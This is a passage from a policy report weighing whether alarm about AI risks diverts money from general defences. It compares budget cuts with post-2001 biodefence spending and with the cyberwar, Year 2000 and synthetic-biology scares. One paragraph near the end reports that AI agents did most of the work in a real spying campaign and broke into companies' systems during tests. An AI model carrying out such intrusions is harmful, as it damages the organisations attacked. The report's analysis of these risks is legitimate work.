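The cut to information sharing is real and probably did more damage per dollar saved. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center warns states, towns and schools about attacks that others have already suffered. When the federal subsidy ended, many members left because they could not afford the fees, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Former homeland security secretary Kristi Noem also barred states and localities from paying for membership with federal grants, according to Warner's office. Warner has introduced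 a bill to fund the centre again. The most likely explanation for the cut is the administration's general policy of handing infrastructure protection to the states, which has nothing to do with AI.

Under the same policy, the administration proposed in its FY2026 budget to end the federal grants that help state health departments prepare for emergencies, arguing that states could do the work better. Congress kept the money. But in August 2025 the health department cut vaccine research without Congress, cancelling 22 projects worth just under $500 million on mRNA vaccines, which can be designed very quickly for a new virus. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said these vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections. Fast vaccines would be most useful against dangers such as an AI-designed pathogen, so concern about AI evidently did not protect this budget either.

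Anti-fraud spending is the hardest to trace. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists financial fraud as one of several tasks covered by the FBI's $11.5 billion, alongside gangs, terrorism and foreign spies. It also includes more money to prosecute fraud in federal programmes, which protects the Treasury more than individual victims of investment scams. Fraud is the one area where a shared spending ceiling could matter, since the same bill funds the FBI and the AI institute. Even so, the institute's $10 million is less than a thousandth of the FBI's total.

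The budget record is clearest for election security. Republican anger about the 2020 election preceded generative AI, and the request to close CISA's election programme cites the agency's core mission and "evolving policy direction". According to a CyberScoop account of the January agreement, Congress wrote election money and staffing instructions into the FY2026 package, which suggests that support for this work also has little to do with AI.

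### Money from companies and charities

Private funding provides the clearest examples of concern about AI bringing in money for general measures. When Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos in April 2026, it promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to groups that maintain open-source software, the free code that most commercial products contain. A month earlier, the Linux Foundation, which supports such software, had announced $12.5 million for open-source security from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies, partly to help volunteers handle the large number of flaws that AI tools were reporting. This spending counts as general defence because repairing a flaw stops all attackers from exploiting it, with or without AI.

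The credits Anthropic promised can be spent only on its own model, cost the company less than their list price, and may win it customers. They help find flaws, but volunteers then have to check the reports and write the fixes. The $4 million in cash can pay for people, but it is one twenty-fifth the size of the credits.

Some of the $12.5 million might have come anyway. Google and Microsoft started Alpha-Omega, a programme to secure open-source projects, in February 2022 with $5 million and no mention of chatbots. If they would have given another $5 million in 2026 regardless, up to 40 per cent of the total would not be additional. This hardly matters here, because the AI-labelled money buys the same repairs as the older money did, and diversion does harm only when the new purchase is worse than the old one.

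A government can use the AI label in the same way. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran an AI Cyber Challenge in which teams built systems to find and fix flaws in open-source software automatically. In the final, which had $8.5 million in prizes, the systems found 18 real flaws in addition to those the organisers had planted, and the winners agreed to publish their tools. The programme was about AI in name and method, but hospitals and councils that use the repaired software benefit no matter who attacks them.

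The Linux Foundation grant and Anthropic's cash together come to $16.5 million, only about 4 per cent of the proposed cut to CISA's budget. Private donors choose what interests them, and an AI company has an obvious interest in fixing the flaws its own model finds. Nobody has announced a comparable fund to keep small towns in an information-sharing centre or to send an adviser to a water utility with twelve employees.

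## Biodefence spending after 2001

There are only two or three years of budgets from the alarm about AI, but the United States has a longer record from an earlier alarm. In the autumn of 2001, soon after the attacks of 11 September, somebody sent anthrax spores through the American mail. Eleven people fell ill with inhaled anthrax and five died (Gursky, 2003, *Progress and Peril*). The government began spending heavily on biodefence, or protection against biological weapons. Better laboratories and disease tracking would help in any outbreak, but stockpiled anthrax vaccine would help only against anthrax. Within four years, hundreds of microbiologists accused the government of neglecting ordinary infections. Both sides published figures, so outsiders can check much of the dispute.

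Much of the research money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. The president's request for 2003 included $1.5 billion more for the institute than the year before, the largest single increase for any institute in the NIH's history, according to *Expanded Biodefense Role for the National Institutes of Health* (2002) by Anthony Fauci, then NIAID's director. NIAID's biodefence budget rose fiftyfold, from $33 million in FY2000 to $1,658 million in FY2005.

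### The microbiologists' count

Altman, Bassler and colleagues (2005), in *An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni*, told the NIH's director that biodefence was diverting money from projects that mattered more to public health. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University was the main organiser. The 758 signers had all received or reviewed NIH grants (Miller, *NIH scientists criticize agency*), so they knew the system well and had a stake in it.

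They compared the grants that NIAID awarded from 1996 to 2000 with those it awarded from 2001 to January 2005. Because the first period is 60 months long and the second is 52, the last column of the table shows the later count multiplied by 60/52.

| Subject of the grants | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in raw totals | Change after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that officials ranked as likely bioweapons | 33 | 497 | Up about 1,400% | Up about 1,600% |
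| Model microorganisms, which researchers study to learn how microbes work | 490 | 289 | Down 41% | Down 32% |
| Other disease-causing microorganisms | 627 | 457 | Down 27% | Down 16% |

The signers published the uncorrected changes and rounded the first up to 1,500 per cent. The correction makes both falls smaller, but the fall in grants for model organisms is still large. It assumes that NIAID awards grants evenly through the year. The second period ends four months into a fiscal year, so if the institute makes more awards in the later months, the true falls were smaller still.

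NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), a reply issued two weeks after the letter appeared, raised the unequal periods as one of several objections. A more serious objection was that the signers had counted awards from only four of the panels of scientists that score grant applications. According to NIAID, the number of panels reviewing its applications in bacterial physiology rose from 21 in 2000 to 30 by 2004. If applicants moved to the newer panels, awards from the original four would fall even if the field as a whole was growing.

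NIAID's fuller count rose, but the largest increase came when biodefence money arrived in 2003. The institute did not say it had excluded grants on anthrax and plague, so the rising total does not resolve a complaint about research on other subjects.

NIAID also objected that the signers relied on searches of a public database of grant summaries. More summaries mention plague than describe research on the plague bacterium. After 2001 applicants had an obvious reason to mention plague, so the searches would exaggerate the growth of biodefence research. The FBI's label for AI-related fraud has the same weakness.

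### NIAID's own figures

NIAID's main argument was that biodefence money came on top of its other funds. Its budget figures, in millions of dollars, support this.

| Fiscal year | NIAID biodefence | NIAID, everything else | All NIH, excluding biodefence | NIAID project grants outside biodefence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 17,771 | 3,168 |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 20,460 | 3,242 |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 22,802 | 3,398 |
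| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 25,003 | 3,478 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 26,243 | 3,376 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 26,728 | 3,280 (estimate) |

NIAID's non-biodefence funding grew at least as fast as non-biodefence funding across the NIH, which suggests that biodefence did not drain the institute's other work. It grew by 52 per cent over the five years, against 50 per cent for the NIH as a whole. From 2002 to 2005, when the biodefence money was arriving, it grew by 23 per cent, against 17 per cent.

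This comparison would not detect a loss of general research funding across the whole NIH. Congress was finishing a planned doubling of the agency's budget in 2003, and might have given more to general research if it had not been paying for biodefence. NIAID replied that the administration had already decided to spend the $1.5 billion on biodefence research, and that the money would otherwise have gone to the Defense Department or the new Department of Homeland Security. That is plausible so soon after the attacks, but the institute cited no document to support it.

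The last column of the table gives the signers some support. NIAID had 198 fewer project grants outside biodefence in 2005 than in 2003, a fall of 6 per cent, while its spending on such grants rose by 9 per cent. The institute attributed the fall to rising costs per grant at a time when its budget had stopped growing quickly. But the average grant cost 16 per cent more after two years, and general inflation was only about 3 per cent a year, so the grants must also have become larger. Relabelling may also account for some of the fall, because NIAID had begun paying for some older studies of anthrax, plague and similar germs out of biodefence funds, which freed general money for other grants.

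In 2004, NIAID funded 23.5 per cent of applications outside biodefence and 25.9 per cent of those within it. Carol Gross, a microbiologist at UCSF who signed the letter, had kept her own funding but called the effect on the community "pretty devastating", especially for young researchers. Although the cause made little difference to scientists seeking grants, the end of the NIH's rapid budget growth probably explains more of the effect than biodefence does.

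### Which germs counted as biodefence

NIAID defined biodefence broadly. Its list of priority germs had more than 50 entries, including influenza, the SARS virus, drug-resistant tuberculosis and the salmonella that causes food poisoning. Three diseases that the signers had listed as important to public health were receiving biodefence money.

Funding grew most for the diseases on the list, including ordinary ones that officials could plausibly connect to bioterrorism. Between 2000 and 2004, NIAID's funding of outside research rose by 270 per cent for salmonella and by 560 per cent for shigella, another cause of food poisoning. Funding rose by 40 per cent for malaria research and by 49 per cent for basic research on the bacteria that cause hospital infections, close to the 46 per cent growth in NIAID's whole non-biodefence budget.

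As Ross (2007) describes in *Misdirection of National Institutes of Health Research Priorities*, the signers asked the NIH to widen the definition of biodefence to include basic research on microbes, rather than to abandon the label. They also asked for new funding programmes for that research and for shared review panels that would hold all applications to one standard. NIAID answered that the NIH's ordinary panels already reviewed biodefence and other applications together, although separate panels at the institute handled applications to its special biodefence programmes. The NIH met microbiologists in May 2005, but Ebright told Ross two years later that no substantive change had followed.

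### The anthrax vaccine

NIAID ended its reply by saying that the new biodefence funds "did not and will not divert resources" from other important research on infectious diseases. Two years earlier, however, the institute had shortened grants for HIV and other diseases to help pay for an anthrax vaccine.

The administration wanted a vaccine that was safe for everyone, because the existing one was unsafe for the very young, the old and people with weak immune systems. It planned to add about $250 million to NIAID's budget for 25 million doses. Congress objected to the NIH buying medicines and removed the money, but the White House budget office told NIAID to go ahead anyway. Fauci called this "an unfunded mandate" in *The growing pains of biodefense* (Birmingham, 2003).

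According to Miller's *Vaccine deal turnaround*, the budget office set out its plan in a letter to a Senate subcommittee on 2 July 2003. NIAID was reportedly to find $145 million that year, half from biodefence, a quarter from AIDS research and a quarter from research on other diseases. These figures come from a statement by two associations of physicians, carried in Infection Control Today's *Infectious Diseases and HIV Physicians Oppose Shifting NIAID Research Dollars to Anthrax* (2003).

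Birmingham puts the whole transfer at $233 million and describes it as coming from existing grants, which overstates the loss to other diseases. Fauci told her that only half of the first year's share came from outside biodefence and that the second year's would come entirely from within it. About $73 million therefore moved from general research to the vaccine, which is 31 per cent of the $233 million, or 26 per cent of the total if the second-year figure was $131 million, as Black (2003) reported in *Aids cash goes to US bio-defence*. The rest came from other biodefence work, some of which would also have been useful against natural disease.

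The $73 million was about 3 per cent of NIAID's non-biodefence budget for the year. The institute spread the cost by taking six months off the grants it awarded. Luis Montaner of the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia, who was testing a potentially cheaper way to use HIV drugs in southern Africa, told Black that his team would have to scale back its aims. Biodefence researchers also lost time. Alex Strongin of the Burnham Institute, whose team was working on an anthrax treatment, asked for five years and received three and a half.

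This is the clearest case of diversion from the period, because the budget office named the programmes that would lose money, which shows how the money would otherwise have been used. The money was diverted because the White House insisted on a purchase that Congress had refused to fund. If Congress had approved the request, it would have provided new money, as it did for the much larger research budget. Fauci expected a separate programme, Project BioShield, to take over such purchases with $5.6 billion over ten years.

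### Gains for local health departments

Local health departments had much less to lose than NIAID. Many had spent decades concentrating on treating people without insurance and had lost much of their capacity to track outbreaks by the time Congress authorised almost $1.6 billion for public health preparedness in June 2002. Gursky's history helps explain why the money came only after a scare. Grants for a named disease or purpose attract supporters who lobby Congress to renew them, but they tie health departments to federal priorities. General grants let departments set their own priorities but have few defenders when budgets shrink.

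*Has Bioterrorism Preparedness Improved Public Health?* (Staiti, Katz and Hoadley, 2003), based on visits to 12 communities chosen to represent the country, reports that preparedness work had made public health agencies more visible and credible, strengthened their infrastructure and improved their communication with other services. The drawbacks were modest, mainly staff moved from other duties and delays to some programmes. In *Emergency Preparedness, Bioterrorism, and the States* (Markowitz and Rosner, 2004), state officials also reported better laboratories and closer relations with the police, but some had feared from the first weeks that bioterrorism would distort their priorities.

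Federal money can also replace state money. If a state receives $10 million for preparedness and cuts its own health budget by $6 million in response, the grant adds only $4 million. Gursky described state and local funding as still declining in 2003, which is consistent with replacement. But Markowitz and Rosner attribute the pressure on state budgets to recessions, some of which began before September 2001. A cut that a state would have made without the grant does not count as replacement. To separate the two explanations, an analyst would have to compare states with similar deficits that received different amounts per resident. The result would still be rough, because the hardest-hit states might also have been the quickest to use federal money to fill gaps.

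### The smallpox campaign

Staiti and colleagues heard growing concern about the smallpox vaccination programme in particular. In late 2002 the federal government told the states to vaccinate health workers against smallpox, which had been eradicated more than twenty years earlier but which officials feared terrorists might release.

In June 2002 the government's vaccine advisers recommended vaccinating up to 20,000 people. In October they raised this to about 500,000, a rough calculation based on 100 staff at each of some 5,100 hospitals. By then the press had reported that the White House was considering the same number. The final policy was to vaccinate 500,000 people first, then up to 10 million emergency workers and others, and then any member of the public who insisted. By the end of 2004 fewer than 40,000 people had received the vaccine, less than 8 per cent of the 500,000 planned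 for the first stage.

The Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* blames much of the program's failure on poor explanation. President Bush said repeatedly that he had no information that an attack was imminent. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which ran the campaign, could not say why it was urgent, presumably because senior officials had restricted what it could disclose. In securitization theory's terms, the audience that mattered was the nurses and doctors asked to take a vaccine with known and considerable risks, and most of them were not persuaded. One university health system planned for vaccination but decided to begin only if a case appeared anywhere in the world, the government reported a serious risk, or somebody found smallpox stocks outside the two approved laboratories. This was a cheaper way to prepare, though it would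 have delayed vaccination if an attack had come.

Although few people took the vaccine, the campaign used a great deal of staff time. In March 2003 the national association of local health officials surveyed its members, and 79 per cent said that smallpox work had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism. Because of the campaign, some departments also delayed childhood immunisations, cancelled family planning clinics, or cut tobacco control and services for mothers and children. One county had to deal with a tuberculosis outbreak while smallpox duties and budget cuts strained its resources.

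Departments that wanted more money had a reason to stress these problems, and state budget cuts were causing some of the same delays. But the complaints are believable, because officials still could not do everything after federal grants had reached the states. The government sent extra money in May 2003, but the Institute of Medicine could not tell how much it had helped.

### What the research money bought

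Even if all the biodefence money had been new, it could still have been poorly spent. In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University counted scientific papers per $1 million of funding before and after new laws tightened control of dangerous germs. *Pathogen Security*, a review of such rules, reports that they found a fall from 17 papers per $1 million to 3 for the anthrax bacterium, and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. The number of papers on both rose, but funding rose much faster.

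Output also fell from 26 papers to 17 for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules did not cover, so it makes sense to divide the fall for each regulated germ by this one. After that adjustment, an anthrax paper cost about 3.7 times as much as before and an Ebola paper about 1.5 times as much, compared with 5.7 and 2.3 times without it.

The rules were probably only part of the reason. *Pathogen Security* points out that Dias and colleagues did not account for the kind of research being funded. Money for clinical trials and secure laboratories produces few papers at first, and NIAID was emphasizing new products. A field that grows this fast may also run out of experienced people. Ariella Rosengard of the University of Pennsylvania, one of only two American researchers known to have worked on a true smallpox protein before 2001, told Birmingham that NIAID had rejected her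 application. One rejection proves little, but others also worried that neither the new applicants nor the reviewers knew the subject well. Whatever the cause, an additional dollar probably achieved much less than the average dollar had before 2001, when a few specialists shared a small budget.

Papers are a poor measure of protection, however. An effective anthrax vaccine could justify years of expensive research if an attack came, and the two sides disagreed sharply about how likely an attack was. Milton Leitenberg, the sceptic about biological terrorism whose work Mauroni used, told Ross that the government had deliberately exaggerated the threat and was spending over ten times as much on anthrax research as on influenza, which was killing about 36,000 Americans a year. On the other side, *Balancing Public Health and Bioterrorism Defenses* (2005), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation,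 cites a *Washington Post* editorial that criticised the microbiologists for failing to understand what security officials were saying about al-Qaeda.

The first two of the four links in the opportunity-cost claim held. Fear of bioterrorism drew attention and then money, on a scale that no AI programme in the American civilian budget has approached. The third link held for the anthrax vaccine and local staff, but not for most of the research money. The fourth is unproven for research but probably held for the smallpox campaign, which took nurses away from childhood immunisation and vaccinated fewer than a tenth of the people it first aimed to reach.

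## Earlier scares: cyberwar, the Year 2000 bug and synthetic biology

The United States began spending heavily on biodefence after anthrax had killed people. The alarms over cyberwar, the Year 2000 bug and synthetic biology came before any disaster of the kind predicted, so they are closer to today's warnings about AI. For each one, a funder can ask what people predicted, what governments and companies spent or changed, what happened, and what the effort displaced, though the last is again the hardest to establish.

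### Cyberwar

The security consultant Winn Schwartau coined the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" in testimony to Congress in 1991, according to the Ponemon Institute's biography *Winn Schwartau*. The phrase compared a future attack on computers to Japan's surprise raid on the American fleet in 1941. Lawson's *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011) recounts that in 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler predicted that terrorists or hostile states could shut down the whole American banking system from abroad. The CIA's director, John Deutch, used the Pearl Harbor comparison in 1996, according to Techdirt's *The Politicians Who Cried 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Wolf*. Leon Panetta used it as defence secretary in 2012 and was still using it in 2019. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'* noted that many experts thought such language was a way to build up defence budgets.

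In the 2010 bestseller *Cyber War*, Richard Clarke, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, and Robert Knake warned of a cyberattack that could cause refinery fires, derailed trains, a national blackout and several thousand deaths within fifteen minutes. In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, and his colleague Michael Middleton traced 25 years of such warnings. They found that officials drove the warnings and that the news media repeated them uncritically, often without evidence of who might attack.

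By 2010, the warnings about cyberwar had led the White House to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and the armed forces to set up Cyber Command. *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) cited a forecast that the federal government would spend $10.5 billion a year on information security by 2015. Communities in 18 states competed to host Cyber Command, and one in Louisiana began building an $11 million bomb-resistant "cyber fortress" with a moat. Maryland won, and its governor expected more than 21,000 jobs.

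Brito and Watkins argued that politicians and defence contractors had an interest in exaggerating the cyber threat. They recalled the "missile gap" of around 1960, when the Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union had 500 to 1,000 long-range missiles and the CIA estimated 50. Their better evidence comes from claims that investigators could check. Clarke and Knake blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil, but three separate inquiries attributed it to soot and dust on the insulators. They also linked a computer worm to the 2003 North American blackout, but the official inquiry found no role for malicious software. Brito and Watkins accepted that some threats were real. They cited Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, as the kind of proof officials should offer, because outsiders could analyse its code.

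No cyberattack has come close to the one described in *Cyber War*. The speaker of Estonia's parliament compared the 2007 attacks on the country's computer systems to a nuclear explosion, but a scientist at NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn judged their immediate effects minimal or nonexistent. Russia's interference in the 2016 American election was a very different kind of threat from an attack on a power grid. In *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor?* (C4ISRNET, 2019), Lawson and Middleton quote the policy researcher James Lewis, who said the United States had built "a cyber Maginot Line that our opponents easily move around". The fixation on infrastructure probably drew attention away from election interference, but it is less clear how much harm this did, since Russia's Twitter campaign seems to have had little effect.

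Unlike Brito and Watkins, Lawson's 2011 paper assumes, for the sake of argument, that a cyberattack could wreck critical infrastructure, and asks whether society would then collapse. Air-power theorists of the 1920s and 1930s expected bombing to cause panic and paralysis, but bombed cities kept working. The 2003 blackout cut off 50 million people and cost between $4 billion and $10 billion, yet New Yorkers stayed calm and directed traffic themselves. Lawson concludes that recovery depends on repair crews and local people, whereas talk of war leads governments towards military command and central control. His examples are Cyber Command and a senator's proposal to let the president cut the country's internet connections to the rest of the world. He recommends spending on repair, maintenance and resilience, pointing out that neglected maintenance caused both the 2003 blackout and the 2007 collapse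 of a Minnesota bridge.

The history supports Lawson's view of panic, although we can learn little about a two-month blackout from a two-day one. His evidence on funding is thin. He cites one author's claim that attention to infrastructure security had reduced the money for basic repairs, but gives no figures.

### A minister's warning in 2024

In November 2024, British media reported that a cabinet minister, Pat McFadden, would tell a NATO conference that Vladimir Putin was ready to cripple Britain with cyberattacks. In *Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster's speech*, McFadden made a milder claim, in a passage about the war in Ukraine, that Russia could "turn off the lights for millions of people". Even so, according to RUSI's *UK minister criticized over ‘hyperbolic’ speech on Russia’s cyber capabilities* (2024), one former counterintelligence analyst called the speech "ridiculous" and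 the think tank's own head of cyber research called it "a step backwards".

Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) argued that such warnings make Russia look stronger than it is and distract from ransomware, espionage and ordinary crime. It recommended that the government concentrate on British organisations' uneven adoption of basic protections.

McFadden announced two projects in the speech. The first was a Laboratory for AI Security Research to assess how AI affects national security, with £8.22 million of government money, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership*. The second was a general security measure to help countries, including NATO allies, respond to attacks on their infrastructure, but he did not say how much money it would get. The laboratory's money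 came from the Integrated Security Fund, which also pays for other security work, so some of it may have been diverted from that work. McFadden did not say what the fund would otherwise have bought. He also urged businesses to lock their "digital doors", as Chatham House would have wished, but announced no money for that.

### The Year 2000 bug

Early programmers saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s, many experts feared that payroll systems, lifts, vehicles and air navigation could all fail at about the same time on 1 January 2000.

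Estimates of the worldwide cost of preventing Year 2000 failures differ widely. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* gives about $300 billion, and Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, as much as $500 billion. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) put it at nearly £400 billion, then more than $600 billion. The United States spent about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

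The Year 2000 bug caused very little disruption. Some Medicare payments arrived late, a few credit card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite worked less well than usual. The Australian economist John Quiggin argues that most of the money was wasted, because countries that had done little also had few failures. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, but neither country suffered serious disruption. Quiggin thinks organisations should have repaired systems only when they failed, except for a few that had to run continuously. He says the evidence was available during 1999, when many organisations entered their 2000 financial year without significant trouble.

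The Senate committee judged the American spending necessary and gave several reasons why other countries had escaped. Latecomers had learned from the early starters and made more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. Some had turned their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem. Others had not reported their failures. Reliable news services had described many incidents in the 32 countries that reported none to the official international centre. Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said that many people were embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. The CFO adds that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on computers and were more used to coping without them. Quiggin finds that explanation absurd for Italy and points out that countries with older systems should have had more failures.

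According to the committee, analysts in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips, the kind inside lifts and machinery, to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 showed a failure rate of 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower. The search for faulty chips was therefore mostly wasted, but repairing old financial software was probably worthwhile. Testing a sample of chips two years earlier might have saved billions.

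Some of the spending had lasting value. The committee credits the work with modernising computer systems and teaching executives how much they relied on them, and Quiggin accepts that it had some side benefits. A company that replaced an old computer two years early lost only the benefit of delaying the purchase. Nobody worked out what the rest of the money would have bought elsewhere. Australia's official 17-page account of its programme did not try to compare costs with benefits.

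Quiggin also explains why so few officials argued for spending less. An official who recommended waiting for failures would get little credit if this saved money and a lot of blame if a system crashed. Recommending checks on every system was safe whether or not they were needed, because a quiet New Year would look like success. Officials deciding how much to spend on AI risks face much the same incentives.

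### Synthetic biology

Synthetic biology aims to make living things easier to engineer. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, identified five assumptions behind warnings that terrorists would exploit it. They called these assumptions "myths" because they considered them misleading, but said they were not denying the threat. The table also shows what has happened to each assumption since.

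| Assumption | Objection in 2014 | Since 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology no longer needs much skill | Even student teams with expert help struggled | Almost all beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial failed the core tasks, though many learned to grow cells |
| Amateur biologists could equip terrorists | Amateurs found basic techniques hard, and many shared laboratories had strict rules | No publicly known attack has come from one |
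| Cheap synthetic DNA makes dangerous germs easy to obtain | Ordering DNA is only a first step, and the price had stalled since 2008 | Prices have fallen again and laboratories can buy their own DNA-making machines, but assembling a germ still takes expertise |
| Terrorists could design radically new germs | Even the Soviet weapons programme struggled to improve existing ones | AI can now help with biological design, though Anthropic rates its latest model below its novel-weapons threshold |
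| Terrorists want mass casualties | The three confirmed attempts were small | No mass biological attack has followed, and Covid was not a terrorist attack |

The objections about skill, which rest on the need for tacit knowledge, have held up better than those about price and design, though AI may still weaken them.

In 2008 an official commission said that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and that a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. As of 2014, the last confirmed biological attack was the anthrax letters of 2001.

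Jefferson and colleagues cite an estimate that the US government had spent more than $70 billion on civilian biodefence since 2001, but most of that spending responded to the anthrax letters rather than to fear of synthetic biology. The changes specific to the field cost little. DNA suppliers adopted voluntary screening, the FBI began working with amateur biologists, and some amateurs drafted a code of ethics. Screening later became the basis of binding American rules, so the alarm produced a useful general measure.

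There is no sign that these steps took money from anything else. Jefferson and colleagues worried more about attention, and argued that the focus on DNA and published data left out the people and institutions that make such work possible. They also thought that the field's promoters and critics helped each other, because claims that anyone would soon be able to engineer life attracted both support for the science and alarm about terrorists. In their view, security experts often exaggerated the threat to win resources. Jefferson and colleagues admitted that social scientists like themselves had a similar reason to stress complexity.

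### Which warnings people remember

These cases are a poor sample of past warnings because people tend to call a warning a "scare" only after it has failed. When a warning comes true, they remember the event instead. In a hypothetical decade when experts issue 20 warnings and five prove right, a list of scares would contain only the other 15, and anyone relying on it would conclude that such warnings are always wrong.

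In 1996, the year Deutch warned of an electronic Pearl Harbor, the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung showed how malicious software could encrypt a victim's files and hold the key for ransom. Their warning was less dramatic than Deutch's, but ransomware now figures in nearly half of the breaches Verizon records. Hardly anyone lists it among the cyber scares of the 1990s.

Pandemic warnings also proved right. In December 2011 Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, told a conference on biological weapons that some governments considered "a mass biological attack or major outbreak" unlikely because neither had happened. There has still been no mass biological attack, but Covid appeared eight years later and proved those governments badly wrong about an outbreak. Even Clarke, whose cyberwar scenario has held up poorly, had warned two presidents about al-Qaeda before September 2001, according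 to a book review cited by Brito and Watkins.

A warning can also look like a false alarm because people heeded it and fixed the problem. Defenders of the Y2K spending make this argument, and they are partly right. But the same argument could justify any amount of spending, so it needs a comparison with places that did little, such as the one Quiggin made with Italy.

Betz and Stevens (2013), in *Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security*, caution that comparisons with Pearl Harbor or 9/11 can mislead security thinking. Comparing AI with the Y2K bug can mislead too. A fairer test is to take a list of warnings drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, such as Britain's first public National Risk Register from 2008, and check how each one turned out. The register gave pandemic influenza the greatest potential impact of any risk, which would count as a near hit because a different virus caused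 the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Where AI differs

The speed of AI's measured progress is the strongest reason to distrust these precedents. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in 2025 that the length of the software tasks the best models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it grows about 35-fold in three years. By contrast, the price of synthetic DNA had barely changed in the six years before Jefferson and colleagues wrote. Fast progress also makes reassuring evidence go out of date quickly. Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 judgement that AI added little to the discovery of software flaws held for about two years. However, METR's tasks are well-defined pieces of software work, so a 35-fold increase in their length does not mean 35 times as much harm.

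The evidence about AI also comes closer to what Brito and Watkins asked for. Clarke and Knake described a hypothetical attack, whereas AI agents have now done most of the work in a real spying campaign and have broken into outside companies' systems during tests. Outsiders cannot examine these cases as fully as they could examine Stuxnet, and much of what they know comes from companies that sell both AI models and security tools, so the old suspicion of interested parties still applies.

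The Y2K bug had a fixed date and no attacker. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* quotes the Australian Treasury's point that firms knew exactly when the problem would arrive and had time to plan. Nobody knows when an AI model will first give attackers some new ability, and attackers change their methods when a defence works. Waiting for failures and then repairing them makes sense when failures are small, visible and reversible, as many scams are, but not for an epidemic.

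| | Cyberwar | Year 2000 bug | Synthetic biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A surprise attack that wrecks infrastructure and kills thousands | Computers and machines failing together on 1 January 2000 | Terrorists making germ weapons with little training |
| Money and changes | Cyber Command; a forecast of $10.5 billion a year in federal spending | $300 billion to over $600 billion worldwide | Voluntary DNA screening and FBI outreach, at little cost |
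| Outcome | No collapse, but election interference, espionage and ransomware | Minor faults, including in countries that did little | No mass attack; skill still matters |
| Displaced | Probably attention to other threats; a loss of repair money is unproven | Unknown, because nobody measured it | Perhaps attention to people and institutions; no sign of lost money |
| What differs with AI in 2026 | AI agents have already broken into real systems | No fixed date, and attackers who adapt | Measured abilities are improving much faster |

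## Choosing what to fund and what to call the risk

The Year 2000 accounts left out what else the money could have bought. A funder considering a proposal about an AI risk can avoid this gap by taking six steps in order.

1. Describe the harm without the word "AI".
2. List the measures that reduce it whoever causes it, then those that act only on AI.
3. Estimate what AI adds now and how fast that is growing.
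4. Compare what each measure prevents per dollar.
5. Find out where the money would otherwise go.
6. Choose the wording.

Choosing the wording comes last because it tends to determine the other choices. A proposal to "protect pensioners from voice clones" leads to a detector, whereas describing the problem as criminals persuading pensioners by phone to send them their savings leads to payment delays as well.

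### From the harm to a list of measures

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) separates measures that change what AI systems can do, or who can use them, from adaptation, which reduces the damage once an AI ability is available. Adaptation can make a harmful act harder or riskier (avoidance), stop it from succeeding (defence) or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). Suppose criminals send tailored phishing emails to an arms manufacturer. The company can hide its employees' contact details, let very few people open sensitive files, and plant false documents among the real ones to mislead whoever buys the stolen data.

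The table applies the three categories to the four harms. All the measures in it are general.

| Harm, without the word "AI" | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals trick people into sending money | Close the accounts that collect it; check who pays for financial adverts | Payee-name checks; holds on suspicious transfers | Freeze and recall payments |
| Intruders break into a hospital's computers | Take unneeded systems offline | Multi-factor login; patches | Offline backups |
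| Somebody starts an epidemic | Screen DNA orders | Cleaner air; vaccines | Treatment; spare hospital capacity |
| Somebody deceives voters | Remove fake accounts; punish lies about polling dates | Fact-check labels; media literacy | Open investigations; in extreme cases, a new vote |

Adaptation measures are not always general, since Bernardi and colleagues also count AI-content detectors as a defence.

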